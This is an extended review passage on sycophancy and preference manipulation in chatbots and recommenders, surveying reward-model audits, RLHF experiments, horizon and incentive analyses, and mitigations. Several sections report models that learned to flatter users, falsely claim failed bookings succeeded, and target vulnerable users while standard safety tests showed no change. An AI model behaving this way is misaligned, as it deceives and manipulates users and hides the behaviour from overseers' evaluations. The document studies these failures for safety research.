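Researchers tested how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took several thousand prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, generated 64 agreeable and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeable replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Some of that difference may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets and the agreeable replies may have sounded more encouraging.

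The scores predicted how optimization would affect sycophancy. The researchers had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the model wrote more answers to choose from, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A version of the model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

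A larger audit of human ratings weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three datasets for how much they validated the user. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public site vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Agreeable answers often did best where the user was right, and in those cases it is reasonable to reward agreement.

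The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral claims. In those cases, agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. This suggests that approval data need not reward flattery, and that a developer can influence the result by choosing whom to ask and how.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so the audit can't show how much sycophancy each would produce. In the formula above, a reward gap of 0.2 at an optimization strength of 5 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at a strength of 1. Even a slight preference among raters can therefore change the model a lot if a developer trains hard enough on it.

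### Training one network on different rewards

The closest thing to a clean test of the design explanation with real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. The copies differed only in the weight on a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would give the answer a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. The weights were 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

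The researchers then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the copies, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the copy that had no reward for Love reactions, these reactions rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. Since only about one message in 1,000 received a heart before this training, even the larger increase would be about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The model's manner changed more noticeably. Its tone became more positive and "bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When optimization went too far, the model also learned to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without helping users.

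Network and size were constant, so the reward must have caused these differences. The researchers measured users' immediate approval, though, and not lasting preferences.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a reward from another language model. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write two grading guides for each, one emphasizing the value and one favouring its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the guide emphasizing social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors.

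A separate copy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on each of the 40 guides. For all 20 values, the copy whose guide emphasized the value agreed with more claims it should have challenged than the copy with the opposite guide did. The averages were 39.9% and 36.9% of tests, and the gap was still growing when training ended. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points.

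This result supports the design explanation but suggests a limit to it. The wording of a grading guide alone changed the model's behaviour, yet most of the unwarranted agreement remained whichever guide the researchers used. They had also chosen the values in order to find an effect. When they repeated the test with 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions.

### Training on simulated users

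Before these studies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if a developer trained a model directly on users' ratings. Carroll described this experiment in his talk. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, talk to simulated users, which were also language models. The simulated users rated its answers, and the researchers trained it to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

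| Setting | How the simulated users behaved | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Wanted to do something harmful and rated support for it highly | To encourage them |
| Help with a booking | Gave poor ratings when the model admitted that a booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk them out of booking |
| Advice on a decision | Gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead with a harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
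| Political questions | Revealed their opinions in how they asked | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model rarely behaved in these ways, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In these tests, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It gave them that encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A company that looked only at averages could easily miss this. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even for the models that behaved worst.

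The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to cast doubt on whether the user should travel, which is harder to detect.

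These failures show that an unsafe reward can be difficult to patch, but not that the behaviour is unavoidable, because every remedy left the exploitable ratings in place. The original model, which had the same network but had not trained on those ratings, mostly behaved well.

Later work partly supports this account. Han and colleagues found that training on real users' reactions also taught a model a trick for getting approval, though a much milder one. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues casts doubt on how widely people reward unwarranted agreement, but if 2% of users is enough to produce the effect, the average rater may not matter much.

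It is still uncertain how many real people would give such ratings and whether a commercial model would learn to single those people out. The simulated users were following instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that one of the settings was unrealistic. The experiment measured the model's behaviour and the users' decisions, but not the users' lasting preferences.

### Memory and personality

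Developers can also change how a model treats people without retraining it, by changing what it knows about them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from these conversations. Adding a profile that summarized what a student had said increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so giving a model a memory doesn't necessarily have this effect.

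Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found the same pattern. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, which suggests that the models were responding to information about the user, not just to extra text. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points. A developer could therefore reduce the effect by leaving the profile out when someone asks a factual question.

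Neither study measured effects on users. Memory mostly made no difference in the companion chatbot experiment, so it may make a chatbot more agreeable without changing what its users want.

Personality is another design choice that can have side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that training models to be warm increased the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11 points when the prompt also included a belief of the user's. A company that gives its assistant a friendlier voice might unintentionally make it more sycophantic.

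The best evidence that such a choice can change people comes from the same companion chatbot experiment, which compared warmer and colder versions of one network. Users' preferences shifted, but it isn't clear that the shift amounted to capture.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests that a model's manner also matters outside experiments. Fortune quotes one user who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Such messages come from a small and vocal group, so they can't show how common the attachment is, but they suggest what a companion app could learn if it rewarded expressions of affection. Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in a few kinds of conversation, including those about bonding with the AI.

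### Whether competition makes these choices hard to avoid

Even if developers can choose a different reward, they may have little practical freedom to do so, partly because every source of approval has flaws. Williams and colleagues argue that any feedback is at least somewhat imperfect and open to exploitation. Paid annotators also make mistakes, although a model usually has no information about the individual annotator and so can't tailor its flattery to them. A developer who replaces people with a language model that follows a grading guide still has to write a good guide. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable failure of training on labels that reward affirmation, because affirming answers tend to score well in short-term evaluations.

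The other reason is commercial. In the experiments on sycophantic chatbots, people rated the flattering version more highly and were more willing to return to it. Han and colleagues found a similar link on Meta's chatbot. New users who gave hearts to a share of answers 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, since people who like the chatbot from the start may give more hearts and come back more often. Still, such figures give a company a reason to train its chatbot to get more hearts.

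Competition strengthens that reason. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's early lead among individual users was shrinking while OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of work on autonomous agents and advertising, according to *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg, 2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes this as prioritizing mass popularity over more ambitious projects.

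*Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as excerpted in ziyunli's notes, also reports how OpenAI made GPT-4o popular. People involved in the training said the company trained it on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If that is right, training on users' choices made the model more appealing without making it much more capable.

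Customers can also resist a correction. Platformer describes a backlash when OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had presented as less sycophantic. OpenAI later took into account that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Part of the anger was about losing access to a familiar model without warning, so the backlash is an imprecise measure of demand for flattery. If someone chooses a warmer tone for her own chatbot after thinking about it, she may endorse any resulting change in what she wants.

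If the commercial argument is correct, it shows that capture will persist, but not that it is inherent in any kind of system. Companies in the same market should also end up selling similarly agreeable models. So far they haven't. With no information about the user, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested gave unwarranted agreement at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models differ in size, age and training, so we can't tell from these figures why some do so much better, but a company can evidently sell a model that rarely flatters people. Customers who want working code or a correct tax return have reason to prefer one.

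### Correcting rewards and withdrawing updates

Developers can correct a reward that favours agreement in several ways. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a mistaken user. The penalty is ln(m₁ / m₀) / β, or zero if training would not increase agreement without it. In the example about muscle and fat, m₁ is e, m₀ is 1 and β is 1, so the penalty is 1. Agreeing with the user and correcting them then earn the same reward, and agreement stays at 30%.

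The correction keeps agreement from rising but does not reduce the initial 30%. It also requires software that can tell when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. A model under strong optimization might learn to get around the software, for instance by selecting facts that support a false belief. Shapira and colleagues proved their result mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty. They do cite earlier work in which a simpler version reduced sycophancy.

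A developer can also overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make the model less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons. If a traveller correctly tells a chatbot that her train now leaves at 9:40, the chatbot should change its answer, but a penalty on all agreement would discourage it from doing so.

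When a correction fails, the developer can withdraw the update, as OpenAI did within days of releasing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. That is much easier than changing the architecture or giving up the benefits of a larger model. But OpenAI acted quickly because the model's answers soon made the problem obvious. If a reward gradually changed what people wanted, the model could keep getting good ratings, because the people rating it would be the ones whose wants had changed. Going back to an earlier model would remove the cause, but people might keep their new preferences.

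## Whether a shorter horizon or a different learning algorithm removes the incentive

It would be safer to train systems that gain nothing from changing people. If a feasible change to training achieves this, the incentive is not inherent in learning from people. The best-known proposal is to shorten the optimization horizon, so that a news recommender, for example, is rewarded only for the next click.

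Researchers have disagreed about whether shortening a system's horizon removes its incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite work that recommends short horizons, work in which a system with a one-step horizon still has the incentive, and a talk about YouTube that suggests lengthening the horizon. They argue that these views are compatible because changing the horizon has three different effects.

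### What a shorter horizon changes

A shorter horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can learn. Suppose it takes 30 stories to turn a casual reader into someone who follows every murder trial. A recommender trained on sequences of ten stories never completes that change within a sequence, so training can't reward it for the result.

A shorter horizon can also leave too little time for influence to make up for its initial loss. Showing Bob conspiracy theories loses the system 100 points at first, so it raises the total only if the horizon is longer than two steps.

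But a short horizon can leave out the long-term losses from influence, so a system may influence someone when a longer horizon would have discouraged it. Lengthening the horizon can therefore create an incentive to influence, and lengthening it further can remove that incentive. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a system must either leave a person alone throughout, for 1 point per step, or keep influencing her. If it influences her, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, and she changes only after the second. It then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on.

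| Number of steps | Total from influence | Total from leaving her alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -20 | 2 | Leave her alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave her alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave her alone |

Cutting the horizon from 10 steps to 5 removes the incentive in this case, but cutting it from 20 steps to 10 creates it. A real developer wouldn't know these totals, and a real product can influence users in many ways, with the incentive for each appearing or disappearing at different horizons.

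### Clickbait and longer horizons

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that a longer horizon can remove an incentive that a myopic system has. In their example, a misleading headline gets more engagement at first, but the reader becomes disillusioned with the site and engages less afterwards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting reader clicks on 50% of ordinary stories and 80% of clickbait, but after seeing clickbait she clicks on only 10% of whatever comes next. A recommender that maximizes expected clicks on the next story alone will show clickbait, which gets 0.8 clicks instead of 0.5. A recommender that maximizes expected clicks over the next two stories will start with an ordinary story, because two ordinary stories get 1 click in total, while starting with clickbait gets 0.9.

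How the developer applies the horizon also matters. If training always ends after the second story, the recommender gains by making that story clickbait, because no later loss counts. If the recommender instead looks two stories ahead before every choice, it always chooses an ordinary story. Carroll and colleagues find the same difference in their own version. They report that YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon as a way to reduce clickbait.

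The clickbait example shows that a one-step horizon does not remove every incentive to influence users, but it is not an example of preference capture. The reader has mainly changed her belief about the site, and the site gets fewer clicks as a result. Clickbait matters for capture because it gives companies a good reason to lengthen the horizon, which can make slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops using clickbait when its horizon grows but learns to make people addicted.

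Their 2022 simulation provides some evidence that a short horizon reduces the shift in preferences themselves but does not prevent it. A myopic recommender also concentrated users' preferences in one spot, though less than the one trained for long-run engagement.

For chatbots, the horizon depends on what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues say standard RLHF can be considered myopic if a step is a whole answer. The model can still infer something about the user from the prompt and adjust its answer to win approval, so sycophancy doesn't require long-term planning. A developer could lengthen the horizon by adding up a user's ratings over a conversation, or by rewarding long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to consider after its GPT-4o update. A longer horizon would discourage flattery if users eventually tired of it, but it could also reward the model for making them easier to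 please.

### Incentives that training hides

Even if a one-step horizon is the right choice, a system can behave as if its horizon were longer. To explain how, Krueger and colleagues add to their distinction between having an incentive and pursuing it. They call an incentive "revealed" to a learning algorithm if, with enough capacity and training, the algorithm would learn to act on it more often than chance would explain, and "hidden" otherwise.

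Suppose a news site can predict sports fans better than other readers, so driving the others away would make its predictions more accurate. Myopic training can hide this incentive because it ignores how today's story affects tomorrow's audience. But the incentive still exists, and a change to the algorithm may reveal it even if the performance measure stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to detect this incentive. In each, a system can improve its results either by doing the task as intended or by changing the data it will receive later, and it fails if it does the second. The tasks are so simple that a system should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

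In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on that number from 1 to about 1.25, and lowers the next error on the other number from 1 to 0. The false prediction therefore reduces the total error over the two steps, although it increases the error on the first.

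The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, so that a system plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | -0.5 | -1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by one point. A system that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages -0.5. Cooperating is like giving up clicks today to change readers in a profitable way. A myopic system should defect, so mostly cooperating counts as failure.

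Ordinary myopic algorithms almost always passed both tests.

### How selection reveals an incentive

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called population-based training. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of a population of systems with copies of the best 20% and slightly adjusts the copies' learning settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, each system still learned only from its current reward, but large populations with short intervals often cooperated.

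One reason is that selection operates over a longer period than the training inside it. A copy that cooperated early in the interval can have a higher score at the end, which makes it more likely to survive.

However, cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because copies tend to repeat their choices. A copy that usually cooperates probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it scores 0, while a habitual defector scores -0.5. Selection therefore favours the cooperator, even though it would have scored half a point more by defecting on the latest step.

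A test of this account replaced selection with an outer loop that raised the total reward over each interval. This loop also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step. Each policy in the test had a single adjustable number, so the behaviour didn't require a large model.

Krueger and colleagues also found failures without any outer loop. They set a Q-learning system to ignore all future rewards. Q-learning estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If each choice followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating -0.5, so the system would learn to defect. But because it tends to repeat its last choice, it mostly observes cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns -0.5. If it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then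 -0.5 each time it keeps defecting, which lowers its estimate for defection again.

In three of the five runs the researchers present first, the system kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, 10 failed to learn to defect. The researchers had given the system one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and set its initial previous choice to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The Q-learning results therefore show that an algorithm with a one-step reward can act against its short-term interest, but not that this happens often.

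### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article to see what selection might do in a product. At each step, the recommender predicted what a reader would click and put one article at the top. Readers who were interested in the top article became more likely to return, and seeing it increased their interest in its subject. Some drift was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase it.

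Each of 20 recommenders had its own copy of the readership. With selection on, every ten steps the least accurate recommenders became copies of the most accurate. The experiment included 20 trials with selection and 20 without, using matching random starts.

Selection made interests drift faster and further. It also made the recommenders accurate sooner and changed the audience faster. In a typical run, a single type of reader dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

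Faster learning alone could explain some of the faster drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders with selection caused less drift than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. The researchers conclude that only relatively strong recommenders could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

This is some evidence that more capable systems are better at exploiting such incentives. But all the recommenders used the same small network, so the experiment did not test the effect of model size. The results held only in simulations where the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

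### Moving systems between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates systems through several copies of an environment. A system that cooperates in one copy moves on before the benefit arrives, so the next system receives it and selection no longer favours cooperation.

In the unit tests, this reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the same level as without an outer loop, although populations of ten with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented every failure in the Q-learning runs.

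In the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce the drift that selection caused. Without selection, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues explain that the separate groups of readers develop different preferences, so what works for one may not work for another. For example, a recommender that has learned to serve football fans would be of little use on a site whose readers have come to prefer cookery.

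The failure matters because the remedy works best when the environments stay alike, whereas a system that changes people makes them differ.

### A/B tests and repeated retraining

A/B tests might reveal hidden incentives in a similar way. A company measures each version's results after some time and keeps the best one. If each version has the same users throughout, its results reflect any change it caused in them. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a deployed product, so the comparison is an inference from how A/B tests work.

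Suppose version A of a news feed gets 10 clicks per reader per day for four weeks. Version B gets 9 in the first week but 11 in the fourth, because its readers have developed narrower interests. A company that compares the two versions in the fourth week will keep version B, even if it trained both to get only the next click. The length of the test then acts as a horizon that isn't in the training code.

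A company usually compares fewer versions than there were members in the large populations that failed the unit tests most often, and its employees can reject the version that wins the comparison. Both differences should weaken the effect. OpenAI's sycophantic update did well in A/B tests, but this doesn't show that selection favoured a change in users, because people may have liked the flattery straight away.

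Reassigning users to a different version every day would resemble context swapping. If one version changed its readers, the other versions would get the benefit. But the company would also find it harder to notice when a version slowly drives people away, and detecting this is a good reason to run long tests.

Repeated retraining could lengthen the horizon even without A/B tests. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 system, which predicted how long someone would keep watching during a session and used that prediction to choose videos. The prediction depends on what the system will recommend later, and each retraining updates it. Choosing the video with the highest prediction may therefore not be myopic, even though the system doesn't plan later recommendations.

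Suppose a video site finds that sessions starting with a music clip last 22 minutes on average, while sessions starting with the ten-minute first episode of a drama last 20. The site therefore starts with the clip. It also finds that people who have just finished the first episode watch for another 25 minutes if they get the second one next, so after retraining it recommends the second episode to them. Sessions that start with the first episode now last 35 minutes. After another round of retraining, the site starts with the drama, although no version of its recommender planned more than one recommendation ahead.

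Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions become accurate enough, this process eventually produces the same behaviour as training for the whole session. The effective horizon is then the longest period the company's measurements cover. If a company predicts whether a subscriber will still be active in six months, for example, its "one-step" recommender may have a six-month horizon.

The proof assumes idealized conditions. Real predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and many sites filter or reorder recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers have not yet studied how much these factors reduce a system's ability to influence people. A developer who wants a myopic system must check both the reward in the code and how the company measures, selects and retrains the system.

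### Removing some effects from the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest keeping a long horizon but giving the system no credit for effects it achieves by changing the person. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it might be unethical for a developer to rank them.

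The method scores an action as follows:

1. The developer chooses a default action, such as showing an ordinary story.
2. A model predicts how the person's preferences would develop after the default action.
3. The model predicts the action's other effects, with preferences developing as they would have after the default.
4. The action's score is the total reward in this partly imaginary future.

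Suppose a site has 100 readers and must choose between a gardening story and a crime story. The gardening story, the default, gets 60 clicks today and 60 tomorrow. The crime story gets 40 clicks today but makes readers fonder of crime, so they click 90 times tomorrow. Under an ordinary two-day objective, the crime story scores higher, by 130 clicks to 120. The path-specific objective uses the readers' unaltered preferences to calculate tomorrow's clicks, so the crime story scores 100 and the gardening story still scores 120.

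Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the system's incentive to control the person's preferences as a means to a higher reward. The network can stay the same, so the result counts against the claim that any system learning from people must benefit from changing them. But the proof covers only the narrower sense of "incentive", so the system may still change the person's preferences as a side effect.

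The method is therefore safe only if preferences are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them, but they say nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable. According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar's own simulated recommender showed that some realistic settings are unstable. Sam's growing interest in tennis may be another example, since the algorithm narrowed his interests without planning to.

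The calculation also needs a causal model that experiments cannot fully confirm. Suppose a crime story leads someone to subscribe to a crime podcast, which later brings her back to the site and also changes her tastes. The score should count only the return visits that don't depend on her new tastes. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that experiments can't generally separate such effects over more than one step, so a company would have to assume part of the answer even if it ran perfect A/B tests.

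Clickbait is another problem for this method, which Carroll and colleagues consider similar to the natural shifts reward. That reward judges everything by the preferences a person would have had without the system. In their clickbait example, the best policy under that reward is to show clickbait every time, because the score is always calculated for a reader who still trusts the site. A developer might avoid this by treating tastes as delicate but counting any loss of trust. That would require a model that separates what the reader wants from what she believes about the site.

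### Penalizing estimated preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues proposed a different method in 2022. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. The developer can inspect the predicted shifts before releasing the recommender, or train it to avoid them.

In this method, the developer lists some "safe" ways for preferences to develop instead of trying to define which shifts are bad. Preferences might stay as they were, for example, or change as they would under random recommendations. The penalty depends on how much of the user's engagement relies on their preferences moving away from these safe paths.

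Suppose a recommender leads someone to choose ten crime stories. She values each story at 0.9 with her new tastes, but would have valued it at 0.3 with the safe tastes. The difference is 0.6 per story, so the estimated distance over ten stories is 6. If she would value the stories the same with either set of tastes, the distance would be zero.

In the simulation, the model predicted preferences almost as well as if the researchers had known exactly how users change. The recommender trained for long-run engagement did 35% worse by this measure than the myopic one, and the myopic one did 40% worse than the recommender with the penalty. The penalized recommender still generated engagement. This is evidence that a developer can reduce unwanted shifts without giving up long-term planning, but it comes only from artificial users whose behaviour followed a published model of preference change.

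With real users, the method would depend on several assumptions that are hard to check. One is that the researchers know how people's choices reflect their preferences. If someone keeps clicking on celebrity news out of habit but no longer wants to see it, the model could mistake the habit for a preference. Another is that the past data cover recommenders varied enough for the model to predict what a new one would do.

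The penalty can also discourage good changes, because no list of safe shifts is complete. An app that helps someone discover birdwatching might lose reward for it. If the developer counts only a person's initial preferences as safe, the recommender has an incentive to keep them fixed. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system with such an incentive may interfere when people respond to good arguments, whereas a system that merely has no incentive to change their preferences leaves them free to do so.

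## At which stage of training deference to the user appears

Changing the reward or the horizon can only remove behaviour that comes from training on a reward. If a language model already defers to users before anyone has rated its answers, rewarding approval may increase that deference but can't be its only source. To find out when deference appears, researchers compare checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save at successive points in training.

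Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, such as RLHF, follows. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative to RLHF, trains the model directly on pairs of answers that a person or another model has ranked, without a separate reward model. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Comparisons of these stages measure how models behave but not what happens to their users' preferences.

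### Conflicting results

Early results for base models conflicted. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in large base models, but nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's. Among OpenAI's models, only later instruction-tuned ones clearly agreed with the user.

More recent studies also disagree. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their post-trained versions multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer or a fake earlier reply from the assistant. They counted how often the cues made a model switch from a correct answer to the cued one. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. The base versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 switched 1% to 4% as often as their post-trained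 versions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely creates this susceptibility to cues. However, the base version of Qwen2.5 switched about 5,580 times, more than its post-trained version.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that two small models abandoned 40.7% and 51.7% of their correct answers when a user expressed doubt. These models may have been through post-training, although Yao and colleagues cite the finding as a result about base models. Genadi and colleagues use the label "Base" for a model whose internal activity they did not alter, and in their sample conversation the model apologizes as a chatbot would.

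Four studies of the same model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, show how much the answer depends on how deference is measured. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, prompted the model to write as a sycophantic character and as its opposite, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Adding this difference to the model's activity made its answers more sycophantic. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote a moral verdict into the model's side of a conversation and tested whether the model dropped it when the user disagreed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three published tests of sycophancy at each stage of training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*,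 focused on preference training.

| Study of OLMo-3 | What it measured | Where this appeared, rose most or peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | An internal pattern that can make answers sycophantic | Appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training |
| Huang and Cai | Dropping a moral verdict when the user states the opposite one | Rose sharply in a late phase of pre-training |
| Yang and colleagues | Giving up a correct answer when challenged | Peaked in the base model |
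| Yang and colleagues | Validating the user when giving personal advice, and similar behaviour | Rose most at SFT |
| Blank and colleagues | Sycophantic agreement | Emerged at DPO |
| Yang and colleagues | Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | Rose most in the final reinforcement learning |

The earliest of these results is the weakest evidence of deference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found an early pattern for an "evil" character, and a model can represent a character without behaving like it. Their result suggests that pre-training teaches a model how to write like a flatterer, but it doesn't show whether the model flatters people by default.

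### Gap, push and flip

Part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A model may change its answer because a claim influenced it strongly, or because it barely preferred its original answer. Yao and colleagues measured these two factors separately for 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and the versions trained from it. The lineages were OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (which starts from Llama-3.1's base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and all the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

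They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, including 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in a test called MMLU. As in their comparison of model sizes, they tested each question with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Three quantities describe the result:

- The **gap** is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one before the claim. It equals the natural logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's.
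- The **push** is how much the claim reduces that gap.
- A **flip** occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice.

Suppose two models answer "Mercury" when asked which planet has the shortest year, and a user says that it is Venus. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| | Gap | Push | Gap after the claim | Mercury's odds against Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
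| Model A | 1.0 | 1.5 | -0.5 | From 2.7 to 1, down to 0.6 to 1 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | From 20 to 1, down to 2.7 to 1 |

Model A now favours Venus over Mercury, so its answer changes to Venus unless a third planet ranks above both. Model B still answers Mercury, even though the claim shifted it more than it shifted Model A. Someone who counted only changed answers would call Model B more resistant.

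Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models more like Model B. It multiplied the lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by between 2 and 20, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few percentage points. Post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when a claim came before the question, even though the claim pushed them at least as hard. Yao and colleagues report that De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) also found, in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, that post-training mainly makes models firmer. A firmer model is less likely to give up a right answer when the user is mistaken, but also less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user corrects it.

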